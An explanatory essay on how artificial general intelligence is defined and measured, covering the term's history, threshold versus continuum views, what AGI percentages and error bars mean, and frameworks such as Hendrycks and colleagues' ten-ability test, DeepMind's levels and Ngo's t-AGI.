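# Is artificial general intelligence a threshold or a continuum? How probability and error bars bear on its arrival

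## What AGI means, and what a percentage about it can describe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the range of cognitive tasks that humans can. Definitions differ on how wide that range has to be, how well the system has to perform, and which humans serve as the comparison. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in its short briefing *AGI* as companies that have said they intend to build it. People disagree about whether any existing system already qualifies, and about what kind of thing AGI is. Some treat it as a line that a system crosses, others as a loose name for part of a continuous rise in ability. Percentages often add to the confusion because people may use them to describe different quantities.

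### Origin of the term

The term AGI distinguishes general systems from narrow AI, which performs only the one task it was built or trained to do. A chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue is narrow, however well it plays.

The earliest known use of the term is from 1997. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a conference talk on future weapons and the danger of a new arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could take a person's place in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an airplane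 or planning a battle. Gubrud also expected real systems to develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence", so he already doubted the human level as a landmark when he used the term.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and others came up with it again a few years later. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. As Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for a title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, as he explained in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He also objected to "strong AI" because it implied that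 existing systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

Goertzel was never fully satisfied with the new term either. He pointed out that no real system will be totally general, because every system is better at some problems than at others, though some can be more general than others. Besides performance, his early definition included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, compares this passage with later, plainer definitions to show how the field has moved towards what people can measure.

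### Three families of definition

Most current definitions of AGI fall into three families. One uses human cognition as the standard. In its common version, according to METR, AGI would match or exceed human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

Another definition uses paid work as the standard. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, used the term without defining it again when he restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (2026).

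The remaining family of definitions does not refer to humans. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The same system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. A program that did most office work better than the people paid to do it, but failed at a puzzle any ten-year-old can solve, might meet OpenAI's definition and miss a strict version of the cognitive one. What counts as economically valuable also changes with what people will pay for, while a cognitive standard depends on whether the system is compared with a typical adult or an expert.

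Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure free of such comparisons. An IQ score only places a person relative to a larger group, they observed, which is of little use for machines whose abilities may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. They therefore turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent (a person, an animal or a program) and μ is an environment in which it can earn rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The formula gives each agent a single number by summing over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward stays finite.

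That number can rank agents on a scale that runs, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), from the simplest reactive agents up to universally optimal ones. But it is purely theoretical, and nobody can apply it directly to a real system. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) praises the emphasis on many environments but flatly rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that led Legg and Hutter to favour simple environments. Every claim of generality faces some version of this problem, since it covers a set of tasks and gives each task some weight, even if nobody writes the weights down. That weighted set is the claim's task distribution, and changing it can change the verdict on a system that has stayed the same.

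### A line to cross, or a rise with no special point

Words such as "match", "outperform" and "most" suggest that AGI is a threshold, a stated level of performance at or above which a system qualifies. A threshold is also useful in practice. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, the company would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Nobody can tell whether such a promise must now be kept without some idea of what would count as having built AGI.

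The opposing view is that ability rises by degrees, with no natural threshold. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told the journalist George Musser, who examined the dispute in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The essay on jasmi.news contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have. In the essayist's opinion, AGI is already arriving, at an uneven pace.

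Someone who accepts that AI capability rises smoothly can still draw a line for convenience, much as the law sets an age of adulthood even though nobody changes overnight. The harder disagreement is over whether any line would mark a real difference between the systems on either side, or only a decision about how to use the term "AGI".

There is also more than one scale on which to draw the threshold. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that how intelligent a system is and how general it is are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. By that reasoning, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, holds that current systems do not yet deserve to be called general, because a truly intelligent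 system would learn far more from far less reading. He and Agüera y Arcas could disagree about whether a system is AGI even if they agreed on all its test results.

A system can also be what people in the field call jagged, meaning far above the human level at some tasks and far below it at others. A jagged system has no single level of ability to compare with a threshold, so anyone judging whether it is AGI must first decide whether to use its average performance, its worst performance, or its performance on a chosen group of tasks.

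### What "80%" can mean

A figure of 80% may be a score on a test, meaning that a system earned 80% of the available marks. For example, researchers gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 57% on a battery of tests of human cognitive abilities. A score depends on which items the testers chose and how they weighted them, and two systems with the same score can behave differently. Suppose two systems both score 80% on a test of 100 items. One passes the same 80 items every time and fails the other 20. The other has an 80% chance of passing any given item, so the items it fails change from one sitting to the next. This difference matters to someone who needs a particular job done.

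A success probability, by contrast, is the chance that a given system completes a given task on one attempt. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave an extreme example in the spring of 2026. He had said that AGI was already here, on the modest definition of an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, R&D World reported. His figure describes how machines would perform at a stated task, and he based it on judgement rather than repeated trials.

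A percentage can also describe credence, a person's degree of belief that a statement is true. If someone is 80% sure that a certain model is AGI, the 80% measures their confidence, not how often the model succeeds at something. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived with its model Astra, it expressed a credence without giving a number. Such a credence can be below 100% for two reasons. The person may not know what the system can do, and further tests would help with that. Or they may not have decided what the word "AGI" requires, in which case more test results won't change the figure.

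A forecast is a credence about the future, and it needs a date. "An 80% chance of AGI" is incomplete without a year because, for a fixed definition, the probability can only stay level or rise as the date moves later. OpenAI's charter gives a時間frame when it names "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for the company to start helping another project. Surveys often report forecasts as median dates, and a median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the chance has reached 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

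All four figures can differ without contradiction. One person may think that the best current model scores 57% on a battery of tests, that it completes a certain programming task 95% of the time, that there is a 5% chance that it counts as AGI, and that there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2040.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave the best-known percentage of 2026 in a spring interview that Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. When the interviewer asked whether he agreed with Huang that AGI had been achieved, Brockman replied that definitions vary, that current technology is "very jagged", and that where to draw the "cut line" was for now more a matter of feel than of science. Pressed on whether this meant "not there yet", he said that he was "basically like 70-80% there".

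Brockman's figure of 70 or 80% looks most like a score, but no test produced it. He was estimating how far current models had come on his own scale, so another person could neither check the figure nor work out from it how much time or effort remains. It was not a success probability, as he named no task. It is also hard to read as a credence that current models are AGI, since he went on to say that by his own personal definition they were almost there, which implies that they had not arrived. Nor was it a forecast, because he gave one separately and with much more confidence, calling it "extremely clear" that AGI would exist within the next couple of years.

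Later in the interview, he also used 80% for a share of tasks. He told Kantrowitz that the models released around December 2025 went from being able to do about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%. This figure belongs with scores, although he gave no list of tasks to count.

### Error bars, and two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a system attempts a task 100 times and succeeds 70 times. The natural estimate of its success probability is 70%, but a system with a true rate of 65% or 75% could easily have produced the same result. An error bar is a range around an estimate that shows this uncertainty. It is usually a 95% confidence interval, which means the method used to calculate it would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. Here the range is about 61% to 78%, though common formulas differ by a point or so at either end. The lower bound, here 61%,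 is the smallest success rate that is plausible given the data.

The width of the error bar depends mostly on the number of attempts. Its half-width is roughly twice √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. With p at 0.7 and n at 100, that is about 9 percentage points. Halving the bar takes four times as many attempts. Seven successes in ten attempts give a range of very roughly 40% to 90%, while 700 in 1,000 give about 67% to 73%. A single trial gives very little information about the success rate. Brockman told Kantrowitz about a website he had been asking models to build for years. During 2025 the job took about four hours and many prompts, and in December a model did it from one request. A highly reliable system would be expected to succeed on a single attempt, but a system that fails half the time would also have a 50% chance of doing so.

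An error bar measures what statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data reduces. Chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, remains however much anyone knows. If 10,000 attempts had put the success rate at 70%, the error bar would have shrunk to about one point on either side, but the next attempt would still have a 30% chance of failing. Only a change to the system, or to the conditions in which it works, can lower that chance. The width of an error bar therefore doesn't show whether the success rate is high or low.

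An ordinary error bar also covers only the uncertainty that comes from a small number of attempts. It leaves out uncertainty about whether the tasks in the test resemble the tasks people care about. Legg and Hutter noted a similar gap in intelligence tests for humans. Short tests suffer from statistical variability, which longer tests reduce at a higher cost. But a test may also favour one culture or one set of skills, and making it longer doesn't correct that. The remedy they describe is to test each ability in several ways.

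## The view that AGI is a fixed line that can be tested

One answer to these problems is to specify in advance the tasks, the pass mark and the people who serve as the comparison. Whether a system is AGI then depends only on whether it reaches the mark. People who hold this view argue that nobody can settle a dispute about AGI without a fixed line. They don't have to believe that anything special happens at that line.

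Suppose a company announces that its new model is AGI but doesn't say what result would have shown otherwise. No test can confirm the claim, because no test could have refuted it. As Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed." Likewise, people can check a forecast that gives AGI an 80% chance by 2030 only if they agree on what would count. Forecasters can use a line once it has been published. For example, the prediction-market question *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a line from a published test with scores from 0 to 100%.

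A written line also makes it harder to change the standard later. Critics of AI can raise an unwritten standard whenever a system meets it. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, saw a version of this in complaints about the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Critics said the test had put the field on the wrong track, yet they also wanted broader and harder tests. Companies can also lower an unwritten standard. Jensen Huang could say in 2026 that AGI had arrived because he chose a standard that a briefly popular app could satisfy.

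### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws the most detailed line so far. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI critic. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The standard is one such adult rather than the combined knowledge of all of them, and it leaves out physical skills and economic value.

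To turn this definition into a test, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrow ones. Psychologists built the theory from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which test results tend to rise and fall together across many people. The test covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each weighted at 10% to reward breadth.

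They then divided each ability into smaller parts worth a few points and described what a system must do to earn them. Some of the pass marks come from human exams. A system earns both science points by getting the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) in the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take. That grade often puts a student in about the top fifth of test-takers. Others come from existing AI datasets. For the two points for common sense, a system needs more than 85% on questions about everyday physical situations and more than 80% on questions about everyday morality, with no search tool and no partial credit. Some tasks are psychological tests, such as the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the subject has to infer the sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

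The authors usually treat a pass on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they allow graders to substitute better tests as these appear. What they have fixed is therefore a list of task descriptions and weights, and anyone can grade a system against it by hand. They applied it to two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
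| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed, ten were for storing new long-term memories. A system earns these through tasks such as summarising the end of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before, and neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4 could do them. GPT-5 lost another seven points on speed, mainly because it was slow with images and sound. In memory retrieval, it lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. It also scored nothing for visual reasoning or for the card-sorting task. Most of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from reasoning, mathematics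 and hearing, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

Only a score of 100% counts as AGI on this scale. GPT-5 scored 57%, so anyone who accepts the scale and the grading should be nearly certain that it is not AGI.

Newer models would probably do better, but as of August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the essayist Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to improve on GPT-5 if it ran inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory. He expected the largest gain in memory, but highly doubted that the model would reach 100% in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues had written in October 2025 that a full score was unlikely within a year.

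### How ten scores become one

A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an average of 90. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one of the scores is 0, and its minimum is also 0. A system that scores 90 in every domain gets 90 by all three rules, so it ties with the first system on the average but is 90 points ahead on the other two.

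Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the ten scores, but they acknowledged that an average can hide a serious weakness. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, they wrote, and would be much less capable than its total suggests. They compared a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommended publishing all ten scores along with the total.

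Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, went further and changed the formula. He objects that an average treats abilities as if a strength in one could make up for the absence of another, although in people reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. In place of the average he uses a family of generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

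Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. With p at 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati considers the lowest score too blunt to use alone, since it changes only when the worst domain improves. His final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

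By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58, one point above the published total, its geometric mean at 16 and its harmonic mean at 0. The 16 is somewhat suspect because it depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be 0, but Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth so that the formula still works. A replacement a thousand times larger would have roughly doubled the 16, and one a thousand times smaller would have halved it. The combined score of 24 also depends partly on this choice.

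Fourati also calculated that if a future model raised its memory storage score from 0 to 30 and improved in nothing else, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore work on different abilities depending on the formula.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored between about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages come from different tasks with different marking schemes and there is no reason they should match.

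A better way to choose between the formulas is to find out whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Developers already try to make them do so by giving a model a very long text to work from because it can't store new memories, and by connecting it to a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long texts are expensive and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If so, a low memory score should pull down the total. For a job that takes an afternoon, though, the workaround may be good enough, which would make the ordinary average more accurate.

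A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% by any of these formulas. The choice of formula matters when people use the score to say how close a system has come to AGI, or set the threshold below 100%. The prediction-market question requires a score above 95%. A system that scored 100 in nine domains and 55 in the tenth would pass with an average of 95.5 but fail with a geometric mean of 94.2.

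### Lines made of tasks and jobs

Other people have drawn lines without measuring separate abilities. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agree that meeting that threshold would be strong evidence of generality.

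Four of the tasks are things that they would expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it

Two require an expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
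- reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert

The last four are at the limit of what any human can do:

- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

A system that managed all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the last four to pass, so hardly any human could pass. The test also does not directly measure long-term memory, for which GPT-5 scored 0 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system could reach 100% on that scale and still fail this test, and a system with a poor memory might conceivably pass it.

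A panel of judges will decide the outcome. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges may also count a task that no one has tried if they think it was feasible. The bet requires exactly eight tasks, but much of the count is a matter of taste because the judges have to decide what is Pulitzer quality and what somebody could have built.

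The video-game task shows how hard such wording can be to apply. Todd cited Pokémon as a game at which the best models could not beat children. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. But the game dates from 1996, and Marcus and Brundage ask that an AI quickly learn to play almost any new game.

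In an earlier $100,000 bet, drafted in response to Elon Musk's claims about the future of AI, Marcus (2022) required a system to meet three of five conditions to count as AGI. By 2024 he had changed both the list and the share of it that a system must complete. Each version was public before the results came in, so readers can compare the two, though someone could still call the change moving the goalposts. Marcus and Brundage also narrowed the proof task after a mathematician raised concerns about it.

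Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an employment test, under which a machine has human-level intelligence if it can do the jobs that people do for a living. His lecture slide on the test lists sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, meeting planner and housekeeping cleaner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than two better-known tests for robots. One requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The other, which Ben Goertzel suggested in 2012, requires a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes and get a degree. Goertzel has since called the human level an arbitrary point, but he evidently thought that a line could be useful.

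The employment test uses the job itself, whereas an exam only suggests that someone may be able to do it, so the test is hard to pass by preparing for the questions. Because the test includes cleaners, a system without a body would fail however well it reasoned. Its weakness, as Aguilera Briones says of economic definitions in general, is that it mixes ability with cost. A company may replace a worker with a machine that is worse but much cheaper, and some mental abilities don't correspond to any job.

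### Objections, and the reply from law

Critics can call the weights arbitrary, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. Without memory storage, it would rise to 63%. But as with the formulas, a system with full marks in every domain would score 100% whatever the weights, so changing them affects how far away AGI seems but doesn't move the 100% line.

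Where the line falls depends on which humans AI is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues use "well-educated" to mean highly proficient, not merely holding a degree. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on their list, so many graduates would fall short. Todd prefers to compare AI with people skilled at the task in question, because employers hire specialists rather than random adults. A reader of his essay replied that human ability also depends on the tools allowed, since a mathematician with a pencil can do far more than one without, and mathematical software adds as much again.

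Developers might also train a model on the test questions, or on very similar ones. The model would then score well without having the ability the questions are supposed to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly advise graders to rephrase questions or use new ones of the same kind. But two graders who choose different questions may arrive at different scores, which is a problem for anyone who wants a fixed line. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people will publish their own estimates.

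The most serious objection is that the test leaves out some abilities. Designers of human exams don't need to test abilities that they can assume every person has. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that the results can therefore mislead when the candidate is a machine. For example, chemistry exams don't check whether candidates can remember yesterday's conversation, because a person who gets the top grade almost certainly can. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many basic abilities directly, but they can only test the ones they thought of. Todd guesses that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a test. He notes that current systems struggle with anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

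Defenders of a fixed line can reply that the law relies on arbitrary lines such as the age of adulthood. Some 17-year-olds have better judgement than some 30-year-olds, but the rule works because everyone knows it in advance and a court can check a date of birth. Judging maturity case by case would be slower and easier to manipulate.

This is a good answer to the complaint that any line is arbitrary, but it doesn't deal with the other objections. Age is a single quantity that people measure the same way everywhere, and nobody can train for it. A driving test is a closer comparison. Examiners sample a few skills, learners practise exactly those skills, and some people who pass drive badly. Society accepts these errors because it needs a way to decide who may drive and can take a licence away later. Whether a line for AGI would be worth similar errors depends on what people use it for, since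 an error matters less in settling a $20,000 bet than in applying a law.

### Which definitions can settle a claim

Aguilera Briones compares definitions by how well they would work as a public standard, using design science, a research method for building and assessing practical tools. He sorts prominent definitions into five families and rates each high, partial or low on five questions. Can people turn it into a test with a clear result? Does it require breadth? Does it state whether the system must act on its own initiative? Does it specify exactly which standard or which humans to compare the system with? Does it keep the same meaning over time?

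| Family | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at most tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Able to do most paid work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of performance and generality | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Human test profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
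| Efficiency at learning new skills | high | high | partial | high | partial |

No family earned a high mark for stability, so none earned a high mark on every question. Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first family could support that claim. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires a system to match that person across the whole profile, and GPT-5 did not.

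Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the questions and gave all these marks himself, and he says nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same ones. He also put together the text for the lowest-scoring family of definitions from common phrases, so its low marks are for a definition that nobody proposed in those words. His high mark for the testability of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition looks generous, since they expect graders to disagree. Precise definitions were likely to score best because he was looking for ones that can settle a claim. He accepts that someone who wanted an early warning of danger might prefer a looser line, since a false alarm would then do less harm than a missed one.

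He also notes that someone who thinks AGI has arrived would reply that if a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, demanding a human-like memory as well moves the goalposts in the other direction. Aguilera Briones doesn't claim to refute this. He treats it as an argument for choosing a different definition, and asks those who make it to say so openly and to disclose what they stand to gain. For the same reason, he records who wrote each definition, who certifies that a system has met it and who can change it. For their definition, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests and graded the models themselves, and nobody outside the group has a formal role in checking the result.

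## The view that AGI is a matter of degree

Other researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single line, because systems vary continuously in how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do each one. Suppose there were a long row of systems, each very slightly better than the one before. The first can barely finish a paragraph, and the last beats every specialist at every mental task. People will want to start saying "AGI" somewhere along the row, but whichever system they pick, the one just before it can do almost exactly the same things. The choice therefore depends on what they want the word for.

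OpenAI has moved towards this view. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company used to expect AGI as "a discontinuous moment" and now regards the first AGI as one point among others. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked what "continuous" is supposed to mean. The question is fair, because the word can mean that the scale of ability has no gaps or that AI moves along it gradually. The view that AGI is a matter of degree needs only the first claim, so it is compatible with rapid progress, just as a rocket passes through every height on its way up, however fast it climbs.

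### Levels of performance

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned this view into a classification. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. They distinguish performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, the range of tasks it can do to a given standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
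|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | websites where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
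| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. For levels 2 to 5, that group contains only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English essays are compared with those of people who are fluent and literate in English.

The general examples date from 2023. Morris and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025 and renamed the fourth level, originally "Virtuoso", but did not rate any newer models. In early 2026, Todd still placed the best models below Competent AGI. He wrote that they could complete several-hour coding tasks at an expert level but were worse than almost all humans at jobs such as managing a vending machine while someone tries to scam them.

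A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They declined to specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, since individual humans are also better at some tasks than others.

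A jagged system's rating can depend on the share of tasks it must perform at a given level. Suppose a system is Expert at 30 tasks out of 100, Competent at 40, Emerging at 20 and below Emerging at 10. If the required share is 60%, the system is Competent, because it reaches that level or better on 70 tasks. If the share is 80%, it is Emerging, and if the share is 95%, it has no general rating.

Even so, the levels can settle some arguments about AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived years ago, while OpenAI's charter sets a standard that no system had met in 2023. Morris and colleagues match his definition to Emerging AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, so the two sides could agree about what every model can do. The levels also separate dangers that a single threshold would group together. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses at about the Expert level, and they think the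 most extreme risks are most likely at the two levels above it.

Aguilera Briones adds that defining AGI by several levels, rather than a single threshold, makes it harder for anyone to shift the standard. But he also points out that there is no set procedure for revising the levels, so the laboratory that wrote them can change them at its discretion.

### Ten faculties compared with ordinary adults

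Morris and colleagues did not choose any tasks, so nobody could apply their levels precisely. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a plan for the missing tests. This group was also from Google DeepMind and also included Legg. It divides human cognition into ten faculties, eight of which are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
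- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

Testers would first give a system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would calculate what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues do not combine the scores into a total.

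The comparison group differs from the one in the 2023 paper, which used adults skilled at the task. This could change a rating a great deal. Most adults remember little chemistry, so a system could beat 95% of them on a chemistry test and still do worse than most chemists.

Few people reach the 50th percentile in every faculty, so a system that did would be more unusual than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, which makes such people more common. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten.

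Burnell and colleagues want an error bar on each estimate and name three sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be poorly written or too similar to one another. They may measure the wrong thing, as when a system answers history questions by searching the internet, which doesn't test its memory. And the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. More attempts reduce only this last uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues also note that it is hard to put an error bar on the best score in a human sample. This complicates the Superhuman level, which requires a system to beat everyone.

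Nobody has yet published a profile of a real system. The three in the paper describe hypothetical ones, and the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a post on Google's blog, announced a public competition to build the evaluations.

### Degrees of breadth

Morris and colleagues rate performance on several levels, but their table treats every system as either narrow or general. Critics can fairly complain that a theory of degrees should not have a yes-or-no category for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". Their scale starts at zero, for a system that can't do any task, and has five steps above that:

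1. one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones (the Go program AlphaGo)
2. a family of closely related tasks (Waymo's self-driving cars)
3. several areas that need different mental abilities (ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools)
4. the majority of areas of human cognition
5. every human cognitive task

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four example systems on this scale, and none got past the third step. The scale is better than a choice between narrow and general, but it is still coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are on the same step, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on autonomy, power to affect the world and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The fourth step covers everything from just over half of human cognition to just short of all of it, and much of the argument about AGI concerns systems in that range.

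Because breadth and performance are measured on separate scales, some systems also have no clear order. AlphaGo plays Go better than ChatGPT-3.5 does most of its tasks, but ChatGPT-3.5 has a far wider range. Neither is closer to AGI unless someone decides how much performance a given amount of breadth is worth. Picturing systems in a single row, each slightly better than the last, makes that decision easy to overlook.

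### How long a person would need

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed a scale based on time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when those experts get time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts.

- **One second:** experts can answer a trivia question, recognise an object or tell whether a sentence is grammatical.
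- **One minute:** they can answer questions about a short passage or video, look up a fact or justify an opinion.
- **One day:** they can write an insightful essay, negotiate a business deal, review a scientific paper or become good at a new game.
- **One month:** they can carry out a plan such as founding a start-up, write a new operating system or become proficient in a new field.

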